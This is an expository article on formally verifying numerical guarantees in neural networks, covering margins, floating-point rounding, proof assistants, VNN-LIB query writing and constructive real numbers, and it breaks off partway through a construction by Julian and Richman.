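# Formal verification of numerical guarantees in neural networks

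## Neural networks, bounds and the numbers they are computed with

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a stated property. A numerical guarantee is a proved statement about the numbers a trained network computes, for instance that the correct answer scores at least 1 higher than every other answer on every input in a certain region. A verifier is a program that tries to find such a proof.

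Neural networks and formal verification both go back to Alan Turing. According to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Turing proposed machines that learn in 1948, and in 1949 he proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. The two fields then had very little to do with each other for about sixty years. The *Introduction* to the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing down properties of networks, dates one of the first attempts to verify a neural network to 2010. Interest grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an input can change a network's answer, and the tutorial counts over a hundred verifiers.

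Turing could prove a factorial program correct because "factorial" has an exact definition. Nobody has an exact definition of "picture of a cat", which is why Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for neural networks. People instead prove narrower properties, such as that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network outputs a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. It gets the most study largely because it makes sense for almost any task.

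### Layers, scores and margins

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, a neuron, multiplies its inputs by constants (the weights), adds the products together, adds one more constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input x and computes ReLU(2x + 1). At x = 3 the result is 7. At x = −2 the sum is −3, so the result is 0.

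Training sets the weights and biases. After that they are constants, and the network is a single function from one list of numbers to another. Without the ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and verification would be easy.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the largest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps them in the same order and so doesn't change the chosen class. The margin is the score of the intended class minus the score of another class. If the margin is positive against every other class, the network chooses the intended class.

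Margins turn a question about labels into a question about the sign of a number, which is much easier to work with. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a last layer to the network that computes the margins by subtraction. The network is robust around an input x* if these outputs are all at least 0 for every x within a distance ε of x*. Their definition counts a tie, where a margin is exactly 0, as safe.

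### A network small enough to do by hand

An example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two classes, A and B. Class A is the intended one.

```
inputs        hidden layer                scores            margin

x1 ---+--->  h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ---+--->  B = h1 + h2 ---+
      |                            |                     +--->  m = A - B
x2 ---+--->  h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2) ---+      A = 3.5     ---+
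```

Written on one line, the margin is

m = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The score of A does not depend on the input at all, which is odd for a real classifier but harmless here, since only the difference between the scores matters. The hidden layer and the input range come from a worked example by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, who treat the two inputs as the pixels of a two-pixel image. Here is the network at two points:

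| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

At the second point, the first neuron's sum is negative, so the ReLU sets the neuron's output to 0. Class A wins comfortably at both points. The question is whether m is at least 1 for every x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

### What a proof adds to a test

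Evaluating the network at two points, or even two million, is only a test, because the square of possible inputs contains infinitely many points. Even the points a computer can represent are too many to try. The common 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which gives about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs. At a billion evaluations per second, checking them all would take more than 140 years for a network with only two inputs. Singh and colleagues point out that a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and that letting each pixel take just two values gives 2^784 images, or about 10^236.

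Programs called attacks test a network more cleverly, by searching for an input where the property fails. An attack starts from some input and repeatedly changes it slightly in whatever direction lowers the margin, without leaving the region. If it finds an input where the property fails, called a counterexample, the property is false. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have looked in the wrong place. The second case is easy to produce on purpose. The annual competition for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), includes a set of problems named SoundnessBench, in which some networks contain planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding.

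A proved bound covers every point in the region, including those nobody thought to test. For the example network, it would be a number L with a proof that m ≥ L over the whole square. If L is 1 or more, then m is at least 1 throughout the square. The bound does not apply to inputs outside the square, and it does not show whether "m is at least 1" was worth proving.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

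Szász and colleagues let a verifier return one of three answers: true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Neither is useful alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. An attack that returns "true" whenever it fails to find a counterexample is also complete, as Szász and colleagues note, but it is not sound.

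When a sound verifier returns "unknown", the usual reason is that its lower bound is too low. Suppose a quick method proves that m ≥ 0 on the example network and gets no further. This does not establish m ≥ 1, but it doesn't refute it either, because the true minimum could be well above 0 and the verifier has no counterexample. The verifier must therefore return "unknown". In the extreme case the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful. For the example network, m ≥ −1000 is such a bound.

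Sound and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, at least for exact arithmetic, but they can take an extremely long time. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding random noise to every weight and bias does not remove the hard cases, so they do not all depend on exact parameter values. Under the standard assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every starting network. This holds even with a single hidden layer whose neurons take at most three inputs each. The theorem allows an adversary to pick the starting network, so trained networks could still be easier.

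In practice they are somewhat easier, but verifiers still time out. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. For each one, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, tried to decide robustness for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, including 14.33% of those for the worst network. Another of the six classified 83.54% of its images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.04%. Timeouts account for 6.58 of the 17.5 points between those figures. The remaining images presumably have counterexamples.

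The competition penalizes incorrect results heavily. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns 0, and an incorrect result loses 150. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. α,β-CROWN had 1, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, had 955. Not all of these are false proofs, since the count includes both kinds of failure. The count could also miss some false proofs, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and can only catch a false proof when another tool produces a counterexample. Even a sound algorithm can have bugs in its implementation.

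### Real, rational and floating-point numbers

The arithmetic so far has been exact. Computers mostly use approximate arithmetic, and much of the difficulty with numerical guarantees comes from this difference.

Real numbers are all the points on the number line. Rational numbers are the real numbers that can be written as one integer divided by another, which excludes numbers like √2. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two rationals gives another rational, and ReLU either leaves a rational unchanged or replaces it with 0. A ReLU network with rational weights therefore has an exact rational output for every rational input. A program could compute this output with fractions, but the computation would be slow because the numerators and denominators tend to grow from layer to layer.

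Floating-point numbers are the ones the hardware handles quickly. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, define them as

M × 2^k

where M is a whole number (possibly negative) with at most p binary digits and the exponent k lies within fixed limits. The number of digits p is 24 in float32, the 32-bit format, and 53 in float64. Every finite floating-point number is thus an exact rational with nothing approximate about it: 3.5 is 7 × 2^−1. Plenty of rationals are missing, though. One tenth is not a whole number times a power of two, so no binary format contains it.

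The numbers also get farther apart as they get bigger, with the gap between neighbors doubling at each power of two. In float32 the gap is 2^−23 just above 1 and 2 just above 2^24. The exact sum of two floating-point numbers often falls between two neighbors, so the machine must round it. Under IEEE-754, the standard that governs most of this hardware, the result must equal the exact sum rounded once. The default is to round to the nearest floating-point number, and if two are equally near, to the one whose M is even.

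A short calculation shows what this can do. Compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, from left to right:

1. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 is 16,777,217. It needs 25 binary digits, one more than float32 has.
2. Its neighbors in float32 are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and it lies exactly halfway between them. As multiples of 2 they have M = 2^23 and M = 2^23 + 1. The first is even, so the sum rounds to 2^24.
3. Subtracting 2^24 leaves 0.

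In float64, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 1, because the format can represent 16,777,217 exactly. Float32 also gives 1 if the machine does the subtraction first, as in 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition depends on the order of the operations. The same problem occurs in float64 with 2^53.

Each step of this calculation was accurate on its own. Most error analysis relies on a rule that Boldo and colleagues call the standard model. If the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format, one rounded operation returns the exact result times (1 + e), where e is at most 2^−p in size. For float32, that is about 6 parts in 100 million. The addition above stays within this limit, and the subtraction is exact. But the addition's error was small relative to 16 million and is large relative to the 1 left after the subtraction. Small errors at each step guarantee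 a small final error only if large values do not cancel.

Rounding error is harder to control in neural networks than in most software, because people use very short number formats to gain speed. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 bits of precision (p = 8), so one operation can be off by about 0.4%. Boldo and colleagues add that makers of machine-learning chips often fail to document their arithmetic clearly, which makes it hard to prove anything about it. According to Szász and colleagues, a parallel machine can also add the terms of a sum in a different order each time, so the same network can return different outputs for the same input.

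"The network" can therefore mean two things. The real-arithmetic network is the function computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network is what runs, with a particular number format, order of operations and hardware. Szász and colleagues observe that verification efforts target the real-arithmetic network, while users depend on the deployed one. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which a person defines a network once and can interpret that definition over the real numbers, float32 or intervals, so a theorem has to state which interpretation it is about. For the example network, the real and float32 results agree at the two points in the table, because float32 can represent every number in those calculations exactly. Elsewhere in the square, the float32 result can differ from the true m by a rounding error.

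### Proof assistants and what remains on trust

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and a machine checks every step. The most relevant ones here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Agda. The kernel, a small part of the software, accepts or rejects each finished proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of a large proof in Lean, explains that bugs elsewhere in the software do no damage because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. The trusted base is everything that must be right but has not been proved. It includes the kernel, the logic the kernel implements, and the statement of the theorem, which is easier to forget. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts it, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended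 statement." For example, if someone mistypes a network's weight and then proves m ≥ 1, the proof is valid but applies to a different network from the one they intended.

Kernels have bugs too. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes as one that allows the kernel to certify a proof of the proposition False. Every statement follows from False, so one such proof is enough to prove anything. Version 4.34.0 of Lean fixed three bugs that made such a proof possible, two in the kernel and one in the system that runs it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal AI models. Each needs a deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check proofs from strangers far more than people who check their own. Lean ships with several independently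 written kernels so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. This protection is good but imperfect, since one of the three bogus proofs also got past nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

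## Write the guarantee as a formal statement

A verifier works on the formula its user supplies, even if the user meant something else. Such a formula has three parts: a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and the words "for every input". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form, where f is the network:

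for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

P(x) means that x lies in the region, and Q means that the output is acceptable. For the example network, P is "x1 and x2 are both between −1 and 1" and Q is "m ≥ 1".

### Four kinds of guarantee

**Local robustness.** Cordeiro and colleagues call a network robust around an input x* if, for every x,

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The bars stand for a distance between two lists of numbers, often the largest difference between matching entries, and ε and δ are small constants. This formula limits how far the scores move, while the margin-based definition from Szász and colleagues concerns whether the chosen class changes, and neither implies the other. In the example network, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises B's score from 0 to 2, which breaks the formula for ε = 1 and δ = 1, yet class A still wins. Near a boundary between classes, a change in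 the scores small enough to satisfy the formula can still change the class.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) uses a cruise-control network whose inputs are a car's speed (0 to 50), its speed relative to the other car (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). The formula requires the output, an acceleration, to be between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining the formula gives the range as −1 to 3. A verifier given the formula would therefore check a different property from the one described in the text.

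The condition on the output matters as much as the input region. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that each choose between five advisories, including "clear of conflict". Properties 1 and 2 cover the same region, where the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to a fixed threshold, while property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least favored advisory. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, proves property 1 for all 45 networks. Property 2 holds for 4 networks and fails for 39, and the check times out on the other 2.

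**Average accuracy.** For a set of N labeled inputs, the statement is

(number of inputs on which the network chooses the right class) / N ≥ b

A claim of 99% accuracy does not fit the general form, because one wrong answer doesn't refute it. The proof has to count correct answers. The simplest way is to prove one statement per input and add up the successes, as Ladner and colleagues did to get 66.04%. Their result only covers small changes to their test images. If N is the number of all possible inputs, there are too many to prove a statement for each one.

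**Comparing two networks.** Someone who shortens a network's number format may want to prove that the new network g behaves like the original f. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two versions of this property: the outputs differ by at most ε, or both networks put the same classes on top. The first version is

for every x in the region, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

Other properties compare a network with itself on two inputs. One example is monotonicity, which for the example network could be "raising x1 never raises m":

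for every x1, x1′ and x2, if x1 ≤ x1′ then m(x1′, x2) ≤ m(x1, x2)

It is true because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both grow with x1, and m subtracts them. Proving it automatically requires a formula that contains two copies of the network, which many tools could not accept until recently.

### Why verifiers look for a counterexample

The negation of "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" is "some x satisfies P(x) but not Q(f(x))." Verifiers usually search for such an x. If none exists, the negation is unsatisfiable and the guarantee holds.

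The negated form suits solvers, which are programs that find values satisfying a list of constraints. If the guarantee fails, anyone can check the failure by running the network on the input that the solver found. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organizers test the counterexample with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Some tools had recorded outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's, so the organizers used outputs recomputed from the inputs instead. A counterexample therefore counts only if the network breaks the property in floating-point arithmetic, whereas most tools' proofs apply to the network in real arithmetic.

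People make mistakes when they negate by hand, and some of these mistakes produce false comfort:

- **"And" in place of "or".** Suppose class 3 should beat nine other classes. The negation is "class 0 beats or ties class 3, or class 1 does, or class 2 does", and so on. With "and", the solver looks for an input on which all nine do so at once. There probably isn't one, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable", which shows only that class 3 never comes last.
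- **An empty region.** If someone swaps two bounds and writes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1, no input qualifies and every property is "proved". Deleting the output condition and rerunning the query catches this, because the solver should then find an input easily.
- **The wrong direction.** Demarchi and colleagues list the safe output range among the constraints of their cruise-control example. The competition treats the constraints as a description of the counterexample. Under that reading, a solver would look for a safe acceleration, find one and report a violation.

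### The example network as a query

VNN-LIB is the standard language for these queries. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained networks. Here is "m ≥ 1 on the whole square" in the syntax of version 2.0, defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). A complete file has one more line at the start, which gives the language version.

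```
(declare-network margin
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (<  Y[0]  1.0))
```

1. `declare-network` introduces a network under the name `margin`. The user tells the solver which ONNX file belongs to that name when starting it.
2. `declare-input` gives the input a name, a number type and a shape. `X` is a list of two real numbers, and counting starts at 0, so `X[0]` is x1 and `X[1]` is x2.
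3. `declare-output` does the same for the output. This version of the network has a last layer that subtracts B from A, so its only output is m.
4. The next four assertions describe the square. The operator comes first, so `(>= X[0] -1.0)` means x1 ≥ −1.
5. The last assertion is the negated condition, m < 1.

A solver looks for values of `X` that satisfy all five assertions. If the solver is sound and returns "unsatisfiable", m is at least 1 everywhere on the square.

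### Choices that change the meaning

**Ties.** Suppose A's constant score were 2 instead of 3.5. At (1, 0) both classes would score 2, so "m ≥ 0" would hold there and "m > 0" would not. Szász and colleagues accept ties, but Roy and colleagues print a sample query with `<=` between two scores, which makes a tie a counterexample. The right choice depends on what the surrounding program does with equal scores, and many programs take whichever class comes first in the list. Ties should be rare with exact numbers and more common in very short number formats, which can represent few values. Whether a program can decide that two real numbers are equal depends on how the theory defines real numbers.

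**Before or after normalization.** Networks usually take rescaled inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, verify a small network that steers a car in a crosswind. It receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's position, and outputs a change in velocity y. The property is in meters: if both readings are within 3.25 m of the center of the road, then

s = y + 2 × (current reading) − (previous reading)

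must be less than 1.25 in size. The network doesn't take meters, though. Its inputs x0 and x1 are the two readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 onto the range 0 to 1. Converting the property takes three steps:

1. A reading r becomes (r + 4)/8, so the bounds −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625.
2. Going the other way, r = 8x − 4. Substituting this for both readings gives s = y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4.
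3. The negated condition is "s ≤ −1.25 or s ≥ 1.25". In the network's variables that is 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75, or 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≥ 5.25.

Each half of the "or" becomes its own query, and the property holds if both queries are unsatisfiable. A reader would not recognize "2.75" in a query as a safety limit for a car. Entering 3.25 directly as the query's upper bound would be a serious mistake, because 3.25 in rescaled units corresponds to 22 m, far off the road.

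Outputs have similar conventions. The original ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, but MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score wins. Someone who overlooked this change while trying to prove that "clear of conflict" is the worst advisory would instead prove that it is the best.

In a `real` query, the bound x ≤ 0.1 means exactly one tenth. The nearest float32 number is 13,421,773 × 2^−27, or about 0.1000000015, which is slightly larger. When someone types 0.1, a float32 program therefore stores a number outside the region, and the proof doesn't cover it. An easy fix is to use bounds that binary formats represent exactly, such as 0.125, or to widen each bound to the next floating-point number.

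**Pixel grid or continuum.** A typical image file stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, whereas verifiers usually let a pixel take any value in an interval. A proof for the whole interval also covers the levels in it, but a counterexample may fall between levels, where no image file contains it. A property can also be true on the grid and false on the continuum. Suppose the example network's two pixels can only be black or white, −1 or 1. The four possible images give m = 1.5 or m = 3.5, so "m is never between 2 and 3" is true. If each pixel can take any value from −1 to 1, the property is false, because m = 2.5 at (0.5, 0.25). The specification also needs to keep pixels within their valid range. The robustness specification that Cordeiro and colleagues print for Vehicle requires each changed pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Without that condition, the region would include images that cannot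 exist.

**Number type.** Cordeiro and colleagues show the same robustness property in Vehicle, using rational numbers, and in CAISAR, another platform for specifying networks, using float64. Most networks run in float32 or a shorter format, so neither version matches them. The number type also affects arithmetic inside the query. If the network outputs A and B separately and the last assertion computes the margin as A − B, a float32 query rounds the result. With A = 1 and B = 2^−30, the exact margin is slightly below 1, but float32 rounds it to 1, so the solver would miss this violation of "margin at least 1".

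### What VNN-LIB fixes and what it inherits from ONNX

Demarchi and colleagues describe version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which combined a subset of ONNX with assertions in the style of SMT-LIB, an older standard for general-purpose solvers. This version had no number types, so queries did not distinguish claims about real numbers from claims about float32. It also had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of the language. A query could refer to only one network, so people who wanted to compare two merged them into a single ONNX file and verified that file instead of the ones they deployed. Queries were also long, and Cordeiro and colleagues count a couple of thousand lines for a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics.

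The worst flaw in version 1.0 was that it had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical statement. Without one, a correct answer to a query was undefined, so nobody could prove that a solver answers queries correctly.

Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues set out its theory the following May. Every input and output now has a type, and a query may not mix types, even where this would be harmless, as in adding a float16 number to a float32 one. A query can include several networks and declare that two of them are the same file or have the same structure with different weights. Queries can therefore express monotonicity and equivalence, and a solver can reuse results about one copy for the other.

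The harder problem was that a query's meaning depends on the ONNX file beside it. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining a network theory, a list of everything a model format must supply before a query has a meaning. It includes:

- the number types, and the set of values that each type covers;
- the models, and the mathematical function that each model computes;
- the meaning of comparison, addition and multiplication for each type.

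Given such a theory, a query means that there are inputs of the declared types that make every assertion true. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change. The ONNX version matters because the same query and weights could have different meanings under different versions, and Roy and colleagues complain that people sometimes fail to record which one they used.

The type `real` in the example query uses a second theory that Roy and colleagues derive from the first. It keeps the models but replaces all number types with the real numbers and each model's function with a real-valued one. Many solvers already do this silently. Version 2.0 allows it only if the query's author writes `real`, thereby accepting that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. Declaring such solvers non-compliant would have excluded much of the field.

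They also wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that the syntax, typing rules and meaning fit together. This check doesn't cover solvers or ONNX. A network theory leaves some definitions to be supplied, and somebody still has to supply them for ONNX, which has no formal semantics of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output." (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) For some other operators, the documentation refers readers to the behavior of libraries such as PyTorch. Switching a query to `real` doesn't help, because a solver still needs to know which function over the real numbers the file represents.

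A working group called Safe ONNX has been filling these gaps since 2024. *Dependable AI* (2026), a statement from member company Critical Software, describes two papers, one on individual operators and the other on the order in which a network's operations may run. The code for the first is public under the name *SAIV26 / Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. It covers a limited set of operators, including addition and the sigmoid function. Each operator has a prose explanation, a mathematical definition in the verification tool Why3, and C code with a proof that the code implements the definition. As of Roy and colleagues' paper, the group had not announced a release date for the full semantics.

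### One specification for several tools

A team that wants a verified network needs to write the same property as a loss function that training minimizes, a query for the verifier, and a definition in a proof assistant for proofs about the rest of the system. According to Daggitt and colleagues, people normally write all three by hand and trust that they agree. But Cordeiro and colleagues cite mismatches between training and verification even for simple robustness.

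Vehicle takes one specification and compiles it into all three forms. The user writes the specification in the problem's own units and includes the normalization, so the car's property appears in meters and the compiler derives numbers like 2.75. For training, Vehicle turns the property into a measure of how badly the network violates it. For "m ≥ 1", such a measure could be max(0, 1 − m), which is 0 when the property holds and grows as m falls below 1. Training to reduce this measure makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the verifier still has to run afterwards. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the verified network file, so a proof about the surrounding system fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

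Compiling to queries is harder than it looks, because a VNN-LIB query can only mention a network's inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example in which the user's variables are a0 and a1 but the network receives x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. The compiler has to solve these equations for a0 and a1, which gives

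a0 = 0.5(x0 + x1) and a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1)

and then rewrite every constraint in terms of x0 and x1. Their compiler turns the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

The solution for a0 and a1 is valid for real numbers, but in float32 it can lose inputs. If a0 = 1 and a1 = 2^−30, both x0 and x1 round to 1, and the formula gives a1 = 0. A query containing the user's constraint "a1 > 0" would then exclude an input that satisfies it, and a solver could report "unsatisfiable" while a counterexample exists. The three authors state that the compiler is sound for a number type only if the component that solves the equations is sound for it.

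Agda proofs show that Vehicle's loss function and verifier queries both match the original specification. These proofs, like Vehicle's language at the time, assume that networks compute with real numbers. The newer compiler for VNN-LIB 2.0 has a soundness argument but no machine-checked proof yet. Vehicle also rejects some properties, with an error that explains which part of the specification caused the problem. Marabou, the verifier Vehicle was built on, handles only linear constraints, and neither Marabou nor VNN-LIB can express a "for every" combined with a "there exists", as in "for every position of the car there is a steering command that keeps it on the road".

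## Decide between constructive and classical real numbers

The example query in VNN-LIB declares its inputs as `real`, and mathematicians read statements about real numbers in two ways. A classical mathematician accepts "x is 0 or x is not 0" for every x, because every statement is either true or false. A constructive mathematician accepts it only with a method to determine which half holds. The choice rarely affects a numerical bound such as m ≥ 1, but it does affect claims about which class a network predicts, its worst input, and whether a margin that is positive everywhere has a positive lower bound.

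### What each side accepts as a proof

Classical mathematicians, unlike constructive ones, use the law of excluded middle, which states that "P or not P" holds for every statement P. Diener (2018), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, notes that this law is equivalent to double-negation elimination, the rule that P follows if "not P" leads to a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a standard example of a proof that uses the law of excluded middle to show that something exists without identifying it. The claim is that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. If c is rational, it is an example. If c is irrational, then c raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. The proof doesn't show which case holds.

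Constructive proofs follow stricter rules:

- To prove "P or Q", prove P or prove Q.
- To prove "there is an x with property P", construct such an x and prove that it has the property.
- To prove "for every x, P(x)", give a method that turns any x into a proof of P(x).
- To prove "not P", assume P and derive a contradiction.

The last rule surprises people who think constructive mathematics forbids proof by contradiction. The usual proof that √2 is not rational is constructive, because the claim is itself a negation. Constructive mathematicians reject the step from "not not P" to P.

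### Real numbers as procedures

The American analyst Errett Bishop rebuilt much of analysis under these rules in 1967. Murray (2022), in *Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant*, wrote out Bishop's real numbers in more than 6,000 lines of Agda. A real number x in this theory is a sequence of rational numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, with

|x_m − x_n| ≤ 1/m + 1/n for all m and n

So x_n lies within 1/n of x. For example, x_100 is within 0.01 of x. In effect, a constructive real number is a program that returns a fraction as close to x as the user asks.

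The order between two such numbers comes from their approximations:

- x < y means that y_n − x_n > 2/n for some n. The approximations are then so far apart that their errors cannot account for the difference.
- x ≤ y means that y_n − x_n ≥ −2/n for every n. No stage ever reveals a gap in the opposite direction.
- x = y means that |x_n − y_n| ≤ 2/n for every n.

Murray's thesis has 1/n instead of 2/n in its two definitions of order. This must be a slip, because the sequences −1/n and 1/n both represent 0 and differ by 2/n, so 0 would be less than itself.

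To prove x < y, it is enough to give a particular n, which anyone can check with fractions. Proving x ≤ y takes a general argument, because there are infinitely many approximations to check. Murray explains that if x ≤ y were defined as "x < y or x = y", a proof that x < y is impossible would no longer give y ≤ x. With the definition above, it does. If x < y is impossible, then y_n − x_n > 2/n is false for every n. Comparing two fractions always gives an answer, so y_n − x_n ≤ 2/n for every n, which is the definition of y ≤ x.

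### A comparison that no program can finish

Any computer program P can be used to define a number x through a sequence of approximations x_n. If P halts at some step k ≤ n, then x_n = 2^−k; otherwise x_n = 0. The number x is a real number because two approximations x_m and x_n, with m < n, differ only if P halts after step m, and then they differ by less than 1/m.

The number x is greater than 0 if the program P halts and equal to 0 if P runs forever. A method that always decides whether x < 0, x = 0 or x > 0 would therefore decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Diener lists this three-way comparison as equivalent to the principle that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either consists entirely of 0s or contains a 1. Bishop named this principle the limited principle of omniscience.

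No program can always choose correctly between "y ≤ 0" and "y ≥ 0", even though both answers are right when y = 0. For a program P, let y be 2^−k if P halts at an even step k, −2^−k if it halts at an odd step k, and 0 if it never halts. Given any program that chooses an answer for every P, someone could write a P that runs it on P itself and then halts at an odd step if the answer was "y ≥ 0" and at an even step if it was "y ≤ 0", which makes the answer wrong. Assuming that a correct choice is always possible amounts to the lesser limited principle of omniscience.

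There is a usable substitute. If a < b, then

x > a or x < b

and a program can always establish one of the two. For rational a and b, compute a fraction q within (b − a)/4 of x and compare it with the midpoint of a and b. If q is at or above the midpoint, x > a. If q is below it, x < b. When x lies between a and b, both answers are true, and the one that comes out depends on the approximation q. Two programs that represent the same number can therefore lead to different answers. Konečný, Steinberg and Thies (2020), in *Computable Analysis for Verified Exact Real Computation*, handle this by letting a function have several acceptable outputs for one input. They also use a three-valued test that returns true, false or, on a tie, nothing at all.

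### "The margin is at least q everywhere"

A lower bound m(x) ≥ q is the most common numerical guarantee, and it means nearly the same thing in constructive and classical mathematics. Constructively, it means that no one can ever find a gap showing m(x) < q. Because the claim is a negation, a proof by contradiction is valid in both.

That matters for verifiers, because many of them split a problem into cases according to the sign of a neuron's sum. Let s = x1 + x2 in the example network. For arbitrary constructive reals, "s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0" is the choice that no program can always make. The split is nonetheless harmless here:

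1. Suppose that m < 1 at some input in the square.
2. The proof for the case s ≥ 0 gives m ≥ 1, a contradiction. So s ≥ 0 is false.
3. The proof for the case s ≤ 0 gives a contradiction too. So s ≤ 0 is false.
4. If s were greater than 0, then s ≥ 0 would be true, against step 2. So s > 0 is impossible, which means s ≤ 0, against step 3.
5. The supposition has led to a contradiction, so m ≥ 1 at every input in the square.

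The argument works without knowledge of the sign of s because its conclusion is a "≥". It fails for m > q, which asserts that a gap exists. Constructively, showing that m ≤ q is impossible does not prove m > q without a further assumption, because the contradiction does not produce the n at which the gap appears.

A second limit affects proofs that begin "take the input where the margin is lowest". If no such input is available, the proof cannot continue, even when its conclusion is only a "≥" inequality.

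### "The margin is positive everywhere"

Compare two statements:

- For every x in the region, m(x) > 0.
- There is a q > 0 such that m(x) ≥ q for every x in the region.

Classically, a continuous function m on a closed, bounded region is positive everywhere exactly when it has a single positive lower bound over the whole region. Constructively, a proof that m(x) > 0 for every x provides a positive lower bound for each input separately, and those bounds might shrink toward 0 as the input varies.

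Julian and Richman (1984), in *A Uniformly Continuous Function on [0,1]*, built a function that does this. They assumed that a program computes every function, which is consistent with Bishop's mathematics. Their construction starts from a tree of paths, each of which turns left or right at every step:

1. There are 2^n paths with n turns, and an infinite path corresponds to an input.
2. List all programs that might output turns. For program number n, block the path made of its first n turns, if it produces that many.
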